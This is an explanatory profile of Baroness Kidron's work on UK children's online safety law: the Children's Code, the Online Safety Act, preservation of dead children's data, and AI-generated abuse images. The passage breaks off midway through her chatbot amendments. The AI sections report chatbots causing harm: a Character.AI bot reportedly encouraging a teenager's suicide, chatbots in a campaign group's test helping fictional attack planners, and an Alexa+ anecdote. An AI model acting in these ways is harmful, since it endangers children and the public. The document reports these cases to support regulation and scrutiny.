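# Baroness Kidron on AI, children's safety and the accountability of technology companies

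## 5Rights and the Age Appropriate Design Code

Beeban Kidron, Baroness Kidron, is a British film director and a member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Her films include *Oranges Are Not the Only Fruit*, made for the BBC, and *Bridget Jones: The Edge of Reason*. She entered the Lords in 2012 as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party, and has since shaped much of Britain's law on children and technology. Her work there includes a code on children's data, the Online Safety Act of 2023, proposed criminal offences for AI tools, and a campaign to make AI companies disclose what they train on. In 2026 she published *Users*, a book on the power of technology companies.

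In *Kids are growing up online*, an opinion piece, Kidron traces all this to 2012, when smartphones had become cheap enough for parents to buy them for teenagers and the children around her went quiet. Her documentary about it, *InRealLife* (2013), took her from teenagers' bedrooms to Silicon Valley. She came back thinking that the trouble lay less with particular teenagers than with services designed without children in mind. She argues that a service that treats all its users equally treats a child as an adult. In *InRealLife, a documentary by Beeban Kidron*, a review for the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, Popova objected that most of the problems the film presents as peculiar to the internet are not. That is a fair criticism of the film, but a weaker one of a rule on what companies may do with children's data.

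By March 2015 the film had led to a campaign called iRights, which Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, described in an LSE post (2015). The campaign claimed five rights for everyone under 18: to remove what they had posted, to know what happens to their information, to safety and support, to informed and conscious use, and to digital literacy. It became 5Rights, and in 2018 a charity, the 5Rights Foundation. The foundation's *Our Story* now lists the five rights as privacy, safety, development, agency and participation. The first list was largely about what a child should be able to do, while the current one calls for privacy and safety "by design and default", which whoever builds the service has to provide.

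In June 2025 Kidron became honorary president of 5Rights, and Sir Peter Wanless, a former chief executive of the child protection charity NSPCC, succeeded her as chair (5Rights Foundation, 2025). She still chairs Digital Futures for Children, a research centre at the LSE that 5Rights funds.

A peer without a party changes the law mainly by amending government bills. After a general debate at second reading, a bill goes to committee for detailed scrutiny, then to report stage and third reading, as Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* explains. At committee, a peer will usually propose an amendment to draw out the minister's position, then withdraw it. At report, she can bring it back and force a vote. No party has a majority in the Lords, so crossbenchers who vote with the opposition can defeat the government. The amendment then goes to the House of Commons, where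 the government normally has a majority. The Commons can accept it, reject it, or replace it with its own wording, called an amendment in lieu. The bill goes back and forth until both Houses agree on one text. The Lords nearly always give way because the Commons is elected, so winning a vote in the Lords mostly gives a peer bargaining power. The best outcome for her is that ministers adopt her amendment before a vote is needed.

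### How the code became law

The Data Protection Bill of 2017 fitted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) into British law. When a service relies on consent to process personal data, the GDPR lets children give that consent alone from the age of 16, and allows each country to lower the age to as little as 13. The British government chose 13. Kidron's first amendment, moved at committee in November 2017 and reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill* (2017), would have let a service use the lower age only if it met minimum standards of age-appropriate design set by the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. The amendment was clever but narrow, because it would not have covered a service that processed children's data on some ground other than consent.

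The version she moved at report stage on 11 December dropped the link to consent. Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Monday 11th December 2017* (2017), shows how much had changed in five weeks. The minister had put his name to the amendments, as had a Labour frontbencher and Baroness Harding, a Conservative who had run the telecoms company TalkTalk. Kidron credited the government with extending the standards to all children, whether or not anyone had asked for their consent.

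The result is section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which requires the Commissioner to prepare a code on the age-appropriate design of online services "likely to be accessed by children", and to consult children, parents, child development experts and trade associations first. The Commissioner must also have regard to children's different needs at different ages and to the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The UK government had announced the measure as one for under-16s, but the code covers everyone under 18, following the Convention's definition of a child. Counselling and preventive services are exempt.

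The phrase "likely to be accessed" widens the scope further. America's main law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, protects under-13s on websites directed to children. During the Lords debate, Baroness Howe asked whether the British code would bind only the chat app that Facebook had just launched for six- to twelve-year-olds, or Facebook as well. The wording of section 123 covers both, because many teenagers use Facebook.

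The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) consulted on a draft in April 2019. According to the ICO's *Background to the Children's Code*, the government laid the final text before Parliament on 11 June 2020 and the code came into force on 2 September 2020. Section 123 allows a transition period of up to twelve months. The ICO gave companies the full twelve months, so they had to conform from September 2021.

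Departing from the code is not an offence and does not by itself break the law. But section 127 of the Act requires the Commissioner to take the code into account when judging whether a service has met its data protection duties (Woods, 2019, *Age-appropriate design*). Courts must do the same where it is relevant. Lord Ashton, the minister, told the Lords that a company may find another way to comply but will have to demonstrate it, and that ignoring the code would "weigh particularly heavily" against it. The penalties are those of general data protection law: orders to stop processing data, and fines that the ICO puts at up to £17 million or 4% of global turnover.

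### What a service has to do

The ICO's *Standards of age appropriate design* describes the code's fifteen standards as technology-neutral design principles. The first makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in design. The second requires an impact assessment, in which the company works out what risks its use of data creates for children and how to reduce them. The third requires a service either to recognise users' ages as rigorously as the risk warrants or to give every user the protections meant for children.

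Most of the code's other standards are concrete. Companies must write privacy information that a child can understand, keep to their own published rules, and avoid uses of data known to harm children's wellbeing. They may collect only the data needed for the part of the service that the child is knowingly using, and may not disclose it without a compelling reason. Geolocation must be off by default. If a parent can monitor a child, the child must be able to see when they are being monitored. Connected toys must also comply, and every service must provide prominent tools for children to report concerns and exercise their data rights.

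The three remaining standards change most what a child meets on the screen:

- **Default settings** must be "high privacy" unless the company can show a compelling reason for something else, with the child's best interests in view. Kidron has put the share of users who never change a default at 95%. If that is even roughly right, whoever picks the default has in effect picked the setting.
- **Profiling** means using data about a person to predict what they will like, watch or buy. It too must be off by default, and a company may switch it on only with measures to protect the child from its effects, above all from a feed of content that damages their health.
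- **Nudge techniques** are designs that steer a choice, such as a large bright "yes" beside a small grey "no". The code bars them where they lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy.

The last of these is narrower than what Kidron had in mind. In December 2017 she called the Commissioner's power to consider features designed to keep users online perhaps the most important part of the measure. None of the fifteen standards is devoted to those features. The closest is the standard on detrimental uses of data, which rules out uses that have been shown to harm children's wellbeing or that go against industry codes of practice, other regulations or government advice.

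A 15-year-old who opened an Instagram account in early 2021 had a public account by default, so strangers could see what she posted unless she changed the setting. Advertisers could also target her using a profile built from her activity. In July 2021, two months before the deadline, Instagram began to put new users under 16 (under 18 in some countries) into private accounts. Its owner, Meta, restricted targeted advertising to teenagers the same year and later stopped using profiling to advertise to them. Private accounts address the code's standard on defaults, and the advertising changes address its standard on profiling. The standard on nudges bars Instagram from encouraging her to make her account public again. These protections depend on Instagram knowing that she is 15, so she gets an adult's settings if she entered an adult's date of birth.

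### Evidence of effect

Instagram's change was one of many that year. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety in the public announcements of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap from 2017 to early 2024. Of these, 42 came in 2021, more than in any other year. Changes made "by default", which require no action from child or parent, also became more common. Wood put 63 of the 128 in this category, of which only 12 came before 2021 and 25 came in that year.

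The argument that the code caused the changes rests mostly on timing, because the companies did not give their reasons. Only five announcements mentioned any law, and none named the code. Wood also wrote to 50 companies for information and got eight replies, all partial. He has an interest in the findings, since he oversaw the code's development as a deputy commissioner at the ICO, Kidron co-wrote the foreword to his report, and her charity funds the centre that published it. Still, anyone can check the announcements, and a burst of changes to default settings just before a deadline for default settings is hard to put down to chance. The code very probably caused a good part of the 2021 peak. Wood accepts that a count of announcements cannot show whether children were better off as a result.

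Smaller services drew less scrutiny. *On the conformance of Android applications with children's data protection regulations* (2023) tested 69 children's apps and found that six, all rated for under-10s, appeared to request location access by default. Most of the privacy policies and terms it examined were not acceptably transparent.

Wood's second study, published in May 2026, is less encouraging. It covers 70 platforms and 108 changes made between 2024 and 2026. Among the four largest companies, the most common change was now a tool, typically a parental control, rather than a default, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Such a tool protects only children whose parents find it and turn it on. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, reads this as a dilution of the code's main principle, though she allows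 that the big companies may already have built most of their defaults. Both explanations could be true. More broadly, she argues that regulators reward changes that companies report themselves, and that nobody has independently tested whether those changes protect anyone.

Enforcement came slowly. The ICO's best-known penalty, £12.7 million against TikTok in 2023, was for conduct from before the code took effect. The ICO's *Improving online privacy for up to 11.7 million children* records that the office launched a strategy for social media and video platforms in April 2024 and later notified the image site Imgur and the forum Reddit that it intended to fine them. It fined Imgur's owner, MediaLab, in February 2026, one of two fines it imposed in quick succession. According to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026), by August 2026 the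 ICO counted close to 5 million child users affected by improvements since the strategy began, meaning that a changed setting had reached them. It was still considering action against six high-risk services. Howse (2026), in *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children*, reports that the office plans to publish findings on the strategy's impact this winter.

### Objections

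When the ICO published the final text in January 2020, Kidron said that families had long had "all of the responsibility but no control", while the technology sector had "all the control but no responsibility". The second half exaggerates a little, because the GDPR already covered children's data and stated that it merits specific protection. But no one had spelled out what that meant for the design of an app, so a regulator had little to hold a company to.

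The most common worry about the code is that it leads to age checks for everybody, because a service cannot treat children differently unless it knows which users are children. Age checks mean collecting more personal data, which is an odd result for a privacy measure. Defenders answer that a company can avoid checks by applying the standards to all its users. The law allows this, but it is commercially unattractive to any company that depends on profiling adults. Their answer is also less convincing than it was in 2020, because the regulator's emphasis has changed and the Online Safety Act adds age-assurance duties of its own. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, now holds that asking users to declare their own age is not good enough, according to Mondaq's *ICO continues to show teeth when it comes to protecting children's data*.

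The other main objection to the code concerns free expression, and Kidron has never had much patience with it. *'Insidious' tech firms must protect children online, says campaigner* (The Guardian, 2016) reported that she called technology companies "insidious" for putting free expression ahead of protecting the young. Her better reply is that the code regulates data, not content. That is true except when a company uses a child's profile to choose what the child sees, because the rule on profiling then becomes a rule about content. Wood, who favours the code, concedes that limits on recommendation systems can also keep children from helpful material, and wants regulators to watch for this.

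### Copies abroad and the 2025 duty

American courts have taken that objection much further. In 2022 California passed its own Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which drew heavily on the British code and was co-sponsored by 5Rights. NetChoice, a trade body for internet companies, sued. In September 2023 federal district judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the Act, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. In August 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the part of her order that covered impact assessments. California's version of these required companies to judge and reduce children's exposure to harmful content, which the court said made them censors for the state. It sent the rest of the order back for closer analysis. In March 2025 Freeman blocked the whole Act again, and California appealed.

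In her second ruling, the judge found that the test of whether children are likely to use a service, which is central to the British code, itself depends on the service's content. British law has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so the ruling does not threaten the original code, but it makes the code hard to copy in the United States, where most of the large platforms have their headquarters.

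The idea has spread more easily elsewhere. Ireland's data protection regulator has issued its own "fundamentals" for children's data, and Australia's is developing a children's online privacy code. At the United Nations, 5Rights contributed to General comment No. 25 (2021), in which the Committee on the Rights of the Child sets out how states should apply the Convention online. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries. The comment does not bind states, but it covers the full range of children's rights, including freedom of expression and association, which a data protection code can address only indirectly.

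In the UK, Kidron has worked to give the code a stronger legal basis. The Commissioner can amend or replace it with Parliament's consent, so a less interested Commissioner could weaken it. 5Rights Foundation's *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code* describes an amendment that she and the government brought to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. It added protections for children to Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which covers data protection by design. Services must now consider how best to protect and support the children who use them, and take into account that children merit specific protection and have different needs at different ages. The bill became law in 2025, and its main data protection provisions took effect in early 2026. The current code dates from 2020 and has no provisions written for AI systems. Mondaq reports that the ICO is expected to revise it.

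## The Online Safety Act, bereaved families and the dispute over enforcement

The Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, deals with what can happen to people while they use a service, whereas the Children's Code governs what the service may do with a child's data. The Act's main requirement, as Woodhouse (2026) summarises it in *The Online Safety Act*, is that services run systems and processes that keep all users safe from illegal content and protect under-18s from harmful and age-inappropriate content. Under this duty-of-care model, each company assesses the risks on its own service and takes proportionate steps to reduce them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that describe suitable steps, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government published its first plans in 2019,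 later told a Lords committee that he had preferred this model to a list of dos and don'ts because such a list goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. The drawback is that the model's effect depends heavily on how boldly the regulator interprets its powers.

### What Kidron added to the bill

In 2021 Kidron sat on the joint committee of MPs and peers, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, that examined the draft Online Safety Bill. That year she also introduced her own Age Assurance (Minimum Standards) Bill. It would have made Ofcom set minimum standards, including on privacy, for age assurance, which means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. The bill did not become law, as bills from individual peers seldom do without the government's help. The subject came up again in 2023, when the Online Safety Bill reached the Lords and Kidron pressed for three main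 changes.

The most contested question was whether companies should answer for harm to children from a service's features as well as from its content. The bill dealt mostly with content, but Kidron also wanted it to cover features such as an endless feed or a prompt that introduces a child to strangers. She won a vote on this against the government in July 2023, but ministers would not accept her amendment as drafted. Under section 11 of the Act as passed, a company assessing risks to children must consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as autoplay. This is much less than she asked for, because most of the Act's duties to protect children still apply to kinds of content.

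Kidron got the wording she wanted on safety by design, but in a weak part of the Act. Section 1, which sets out the Act's purposes, requires services to be "safe by design" and to give children a higher standard of protection than adults. The wording on age assurance is the firmest. Where the Act requires age checks to keep children away from pornography, those checks must be "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. Ofcom must also report on how services use age assurance and how well it works. Its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) covers pornography, social media and dating services.

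The difference in wording seems to have mattered. Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped devise the duty-of-care approach, told the Lords committee in November 2026 that Ofcom's codes concentrate on taking content down and highly effective age checks, the two things the Act specifically asked for. She had assumed that the regulator would go further without explicit direction.

### Access to a dead child's data

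The joint committee also recommended making it easier for bereaved families to get data from technology companies, a measure that Kidron needed several more years to secure. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide online. Her father Ian, the family's lawyers and the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, fought for years to get data about her use of Instagram and Pinterest from the companies. In 2022 the coroner found that both services had "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". He could hardly have reached that finding without the data, and few families could sustain such a fight.

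A coroner investigating a child's death needs companies to keep the child's data, since services delete the data of inactive accounts after a short time, and then to hand it over. Section 101 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom use its information-gathering powers to obtain data on a coroner's behalf. Kidron secured the government's agreement to put a measure on keeping the data into the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. That bill fell when the 2024 election was called, and an attempt to rescue the measure in Parliament's last days failed. The measure passed in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets a coroner ask Ofcom for a data preservation notice ordering a service to keep a dead child's data. Kidron had proposed making the notices automatic, but ministers refused.

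By October 2025 Kidron was telling the Lords that the new law was not helping families. In speeches reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, she said that coroners were not routinely asking for notices and Ofcom was not routinely using its section 101 powers. Some coroners did not know they could ask, and others wanted to wait for the police, not realising that the data might be gone by then. Kidron had eight letters from the government listing who had been written to and what guidance had gone out, "but still bereaved parents come to my door". One mother who asked the police for her daughter's data was told to try Ellen Roome, another bereaved mother, who supposedly knew more about the law than the whole Gloucestershire force. Roome told Kidron that the police, who had downloaded her son Jools's data in 2022, were only beginning to examine it in January 2026. Campaigners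 call the measure Jools' law.

These are individual cases, and Kidron did not say how many notices coroners had requested or missed. But the government did not dispute the problem. At committee in January 2026, she proposed that coroners should have to notify Ofcom within five days of a child's death, which would trigger a preservation request. She also wanted a statutory code requiring police to treat online harm as a primary line of inquiry, seize devices early and record what services had recommended to the child. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, objected that the duty on coroners would cover every death of a child over five, including deaths from cancer or in a road collision. Kidron replied that sick children could surely be exempted, and that she would like to know how many children had died in car crashes because someone was on the phone.

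In March the government conceded the principle. Its amendments made preservation the default whenever a child aged five or over dies, and Kidron accepted an exception for deaths from causes such as illness or road accidents. Three disagreements remained when she spoke on 11 March.

The first was how wide the exception should be. The government's wording let a coroner decide that a notice would serve "no purpose" because the information was irrelevant to the death. Kidron thought this too broad, since it again relied on a judgment that coroners had been getting wrong. She did not blame them, having argued in January that a coroner cannot be expected to know that pausing on a post can change what an algorithm shows a child next. Levitt answered that coroners should make an exception only where online activity was clearly irrelevant. The explanatory notes would say so, and she would ask the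 Chief Coroner to consider issuing guidance. Kidron immediately replied that "clearly irrelevant" would have been the perfect phrase to put in the bill. She was right about the drafting, because explanatory notes can help a court to read a statute but do not bind a coroner as the statute does. Levitt was willing to keep talking but promised no new wording.

Kidron and Levitt also disagreed about how long data should initially be preserved. The government had cut the period from a year to six months. Kidron said that 45% of inquests take longer than six months and 18% take more than a year, so parents would be tracking the deadline and worrying that someone would forget to extend the notice. Levitt replied that the six months were meant to give the coroner time to decide whether the data mattered, regardless of the date of the inquest, and that the coroner could extend the notice simply by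 deciding to. She considered the shorter period proportionate because automatic notices would preserve far more data than before, including messages from other people who had been in touch with the child. Levitt made a similar case against Kidron's own amendments, which she read as covering data with no bearing on the death. She argued that keeping so much third-party data would risk breaching the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

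The privacy argument is serious, because those other people will often be children too. But it is a better argument for reviewing a notice at six months than for letting it lapse if nobody acts. Levitt partly conceded this when she said that coroners should make a positive decision at that point and, if in doubt, extend. Even under Kidron's twelve months, nearly one inquest in five would depend on an extension, by her own figures.

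The third problem is outside Parliament's control. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what American companies may disclose about their users' communications, and most of the large platforms are American. A preservation notice can make a company keep data that American law may not allow it to release. Kidron read out a letter in which a minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the interpretation of the US statute "not settled" and reported talks between officials, Ofcom and the companies. The letter did not mention any talks between ministers and their American counterparts, on which she believes the whole system depends. The previous government had promised almost two years earlier to make this a priority.

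Kidron withdrew her amendments late at night, when no vote was practical. She accepted that police guidance could stay outside statute, as the government wanted. She warned ministers that she and the families would be "back again with fury" if the arrangement failed. The bill became the Crime and Policing Act later in 2026.

### The case against Ofcom

Kidron sees the trouble over preservation notices as part of a wider failure to implement the Online Safety Act. 5Rights Foundation made the general case in February 2025, while she still chaired it, in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a joint briefing with other charities. The briefing said Ofcom was concentrating on content and takedown and not requiring companies to build in safety measures upstream. It also criticised the codes' "safe harbour", under which a company that follows a code's measures counts as having met its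 duty. 5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* warned that companies could drop existing safety measures and still comply. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Motion to Regret* (2025), the complaint was that the codes set a maximum standard of safety when they should set a minimum.

Kidron also wants individuals to have somewhere to take complaints. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual cases. In December 2025 she recalled that the government had strongly resisted an ombudsman while Parliament was debating the Act, while Ireland, whose government she was advising at the time, created one. She called it inadequate for Ofcom to have only an emerging harms unit that waits for people to fill in a form. An ombudsman could help with the slowness she criticises, since complaints would show Ofcom where harm was occurring, but it would not by itself strengthen Ofcom's sanctions.

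Kidron's best-known line about enforcement was wrong. She told the Lords on 18 March 2026 that the process had so far produced "one fine of £55,000". Two weeks earlier, a ministerial answer had put the total at eight fines on five providers, worth £2 million (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Act 2023*, 2026). Antoniou had also reported a record fine of £1.35 million on the pornography company 8579 LLC (*Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*, 2026). The day after Kidron spoke, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £450,000 for lacking age checks and a further £70,000 for other failures (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026).

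She had quoted the amount paid. Hoddinott and Storey, in *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, found that Ofcom had imposed about £3 million in fines and received £55,000, all of it from Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site. Itai Tech was fined £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for not answering an information request. Describing the figure correctly would have supported her argument just as well. The figure was also hard to check, because in April Ofcom refused, in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), to disclose how many fines had been paid, on the ground that the Communications Act 2003 bars it from releasing information about particular businesses.

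Six months later, Ofcom's online safety director told the Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that sum. Griffiths explains that most early enforcement was against small, risky services based abroad. If a company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom must trace people and property in other countries and may need a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. To make this harder, some companies have set themselves up in jurisdictions that require little disclosure. Griffiths expects the large platforms, which usually have assets in Britain, to be more likely to pay.

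Ofcom can also ask a court for "business disruption measures", which cut a site off from income or from British users. It cannot get them merely because a company has not paid, or against a site that has blocked British visitors for now but could easily let them back in. Griffiths suggests removing both limits, extending court orders automatically to copies of a banned site, and letting Ofcom require urgent interim action without going to court first. Ofcom now accepts part of Kidron's complaint, but it attributes the weakness to its limited powers, while she attributes much of it to how the regulator uses them.

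Ofcom also argues that fines are the wrong measure of its enforcement. Its enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, told Hoddinott and Storey that the regulator measures success by outcomes. AVS Group, for example, had not paid its £1 million fine but had introduced age checks. In October 2026 Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the next phase was about changing companies' behaviour and "not just fines or keeping score" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

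This is a reasonable standard, and so far Ofcom is not meeting it. The day after Cheshire's evidence, Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first in a series that the Act requires at least every three years. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports that the share of children who came across harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months of the children's duties, which began in July 2025. An earlier Ofcom survey, covered by the technology news site DIGIT, had found that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds came across such content within four weeks. TikTok and YouTube had not committed to significant changes, maintaining that their feeds were already safe for children.

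William (2026), in *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, describes the finding as no significant change in the number of children suffering harm, but it concerns exposure, which is not the same as harm. The figure is a share of children, so it counts a child who saw one bad post the same as a child who saw hundreds, and could miss a fall in how much each child sees. Nine months is also early for a law that Woodhouse expects to be fully in force only by mid-2027. Still, the result is not good news, because the figure should have moved at least a little if companies had made their feeds markedly safer.

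On 3 November 2026 the Lords committee put the finding to Kidron, Wright, Woods and Collins. The transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), shows that Wright, Woods and Collins all defended the Act's structure. Wright suggested that exposure might be unchanged because new harms were multiplying as fast as companies dealt with old ones. He also thought the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Collins accused Ofcom of misreading the Act. Ofcom says platforms have no general obligation to look for illegal content proactively, but he believes Parliament imposed one. Woods warned that starting again would give companies a reason to stop complying with the present rules. A week later, in the Hansard Society podcast *Taking on Big Tech*, Kidron asked how Parliament can make sure that regulators deliver what legislation was meant to achieve.

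Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, doubts that the problem is Ofcom's timidity. Smith, who writes about internet law, has argued for years that the Act is badly designed. Ofcom says it is slow because it must consult, gather evidence, respect human rights law and hear from the companies, and Smith thinks a regulator with such wide powers should have to do these things. A company has to be able to tell in advance what the law requires of it. Most of the companies are also far smaller than Instagram. The government estimated that 25,000 British providers would be in scope and that 80% of them would have fewer than ten staff. Smith's argument is a stronger objection to giving Ofcom vaguer powers than to imposing a duty on the largest platforms to change a specific feature, which is closer to what Kidron sought in 2023.

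### The under-16 ban

On 21 January 2026, while peers were arguing about the Act, the Lords backed a blunter measure, an amendment by the Conservative peer Lord Nash to restrict under-16s' use of social media. UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) records a government defeat by 261 votes to 150, with Kidron voting in favour. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher who has put his name to several of her amendments, voted against. Lords votes are mostly a way to put pressure on the government, so hers does not prove that she thinks a ban is the best remedy. But it is slightly at odds with her earlier work, which aimed to make services suitable for the children who use them.

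The government is now preparing a ban of its own, and its scope has been growing. On 2 November a minister told MPs that it would cover platforms that are meant for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm. The culture secretary has suggested that it might extend to online marketplaces with messaging. Coldicutt writes in *Why can't the UK make good online safety policy?* (2026) that the draft regulations now reach any popular service with a content recommender system or private messaging. Parliament can approve or reject regulations but cannot amend them, so an MP who supports a ban on TikTok but not on messaging apps would have to vote for both or neither.

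Coldicutt, who has worked on online safety since 2000, expects the ban to move the risks elsewhere. Children will go to more obscure sites, use a parent's login and see recommendations meant for adults, or pass the time with AI bots. They will lose much of what is useful online and get no new youth clubs or libraries in return. She also objects that the government finds it easier to intervene in the lives of millions of children than to pass product safety law for a handful of companies. Much of this is prediction, and a supporter could answer that a ban can reduce the time most children spend on these services even if some get around it. But her call for product safety law is close to Kidron's own argument for safety by design. Enforcement will depend on age checks, and most of those now used under the Act are designed to identify people aged 18 and over. Ofcom is not yet convinced that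 platforms with a minimum age of 13 can keep younger children out, and telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old is harder.

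## AI-generated abuse images and chatbots

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for services where people see what others have posted, but an AI system can make a harmful picture or message itself. In 2025 and 2026 Kidron tried to close this gap through the Crime and Policing Bill, a Home Office bill. She had more success with abuse images than with chatbots.

### The image-generator offence

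Kidron worked with a specialist police unit on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and thanked the unit in the Lords in October 2025. In speeches collected in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, she described a long wait for an offence aimed at the tools used to make this material. She said the offence was left out of two earlier bills because of possible legal challenges, operational difficulties and the limited capacity of Ofcom and the National Crime Agency (NCA).

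The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* finally made it a crime to make or adapt a thing for use in creating CSAM, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence covers the whole of the UK, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

A person commits the offence if they further train an open image model on abuse images until it reliably produces new ones. Anyone who keeps a copy of that model without a legal defence also commits it. The company that released the original model does not commit the offence, even if a determined user can get abuse images out of it, because nobody made the original model for that purpose.

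Kidron objected to this limit. She told peers that ministers had taken an amendment of hers and narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively" created to produce abuse. The offence is broader than that. Its wording does not include "exclusively", and a government change in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Second Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) made clear that an online service can count as a generator. But she was right that the offence does not cover general-purpose models. Her example was Stable Diffusion, an open-source image model. She said the BBC reported in 2023 that people were using it to make CSAM, and Stanford researchers later found such material in its training data.

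### Amendment 209

Kidron proposed compulsory risk assessment for general-purpose models at committee in November 2025, as amendment 266, and again on 2 March 2026, as amendment 209, which added deadlines. Any provider of an online service, including generative AI, would have to assess how likely people were to use the service to create CSAM. A provider that found a risk would have two working days to report it to Ofcom, or to the NCA if the Online Safety Act did not cover the service. It would then have to agree steps to reduce the risk "within 14 days". Kidron described this as a deadline for mitigation, but the wording could also mean that the provider need only agree a plan by then. The latter interpretation is more workable, since a company can block some prompts in a fortnight but may need much longer to retrain a model.

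A provider outside the Online Safety Act that failed to agree or carry out these steps would commit an offence. The NCA could then impose a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The £18 million limit would apply to every firm with revenue below £180 million, so a small developer could face a larger penalty relative to its revenue than a large one. The maximum would be six years' revenue for a firm with revenue of £3 million, and £400 million for a firm with revenue of £4 billion. Providers inside the Act would face Ofcom's existing powers instead.

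The government offered a legal defence for testing. Checking whether a model will produce CSAM may involve making some, which is a crime, so even a conscientious company needs legal protection. The defence allows people authorised by the Secretary of State to run such tests. Kidron welcomed this but called it "permission, not obligation". The defence and a duty to test belong together, because the law can hardly require a test that it also forbids, and a defence alone does nothing about companies that would prefer not to know what their models can produce.

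Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, argued that amendment 209 would duplicate existing regulation, create legal uncertainty and draw the NCA away from catching offenders. He had a point about the drafting, because the amendment did not define "online service" and, read literally, would have required any business with a website, such as a florist, to assess the risk of CSAM. He also said that a new government amendment, tabled that day, would bring AI services under the Online Safety Act. Kidron replied that officials had just told her the government amendment was meant only for chatbots. She offered to avoid a vote if Hanson would either confirm that it covered the subject of amendment 209 or keep the question open until third reading, but he did neither.

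She lost by 121 votes to 145. UK Parliament's division list shows that only 11 Conservatives voted, all for her amendment. The rest of the party, the official opposition, did not vote, as she had predicted, and that probably decided the result. Sixteen days later, 79 Conservatives voted for her amendment on chatbots.

### The gap around chatbots

An AI chatbot is a generative AI system that converses with its user much as a person would. The Online Safety Act's main duties apply to search engines and to services where users can come across each other's content, so a chatbot that talks to one user at a time may not be covered. Kidron said in October 2025 that Parliament and Ofcom disagreed about the Act's scope. Even where the Act applies, Ofcom does not have to take up a family's complaint. The police could arrest an adult who spent months grooming a child, but they do not recognise a chatbot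 as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue when a chatbot does the same.

Kidron moved her amendments on 18 March, in a speech reprinted by Parallel Parliament. She began her evidence with Sewell Setzer, an American teenager who died by suicide and whose mother, Megan Garcia, had come to Parliament two weeks earlier. Kidron said a chatbot on Character.AI had "captured" the boy, coerced and bullied him, and finally encouraged him to kill himself. She said his death had led the company to restrict the chatbot to adults, while many similar products remained open to children. This is a campaigner's retelling of the family's case, and one death cannot show how common such harm is. But it helps explain why existing remedies looked inadequate to her, since the only safeguard she could point to was one the company adopted after his death.

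Her second piece of evidence was a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the week before. Its researchers posed as people planning attacks in the United States, including a school shooting and an attack on a synagogue. Kidron reported that eight of the ten chatbots they tried would help with rehearsal, tactics or choosing a site. One wished its user "happy (and safe) shooting!" The result is alarming, but it is a count of chatbots rather than replies, so it doesn't show how often each one would help. She also read out a Reddit post in which an anonymous user claimed that Amazon's Alexa+ assistant had asked a small girl what she was wearing, though this single anecdote added little.

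### What her chatbot amendments said

Amendment 422D, the first of six linked clauses, would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or real-world violence, or offering tactics or targets for it. The offence would also have covered content that threatens national security or encourages activity that threatens public safety. Releasing a chatbot without assessing these risks, or without acting on a risk already found, would also have been an offence. The maximum sentence would have been five years.

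The second clause was the longest, and carried the same maximum. It applied to any chatbot that produced illegal content for anyone, and to several further kinds of output when the user was under 18:

- content that the Online Safety Act already classes as harmful to children
- a chatbot posing as human in a way likely to mislead a child
- "exploitative design", meaning content presented with the intent or effect of coercively or detrimentally prolonging the conversation
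- content detrimental to equal treatment, privacy or the security of personal information

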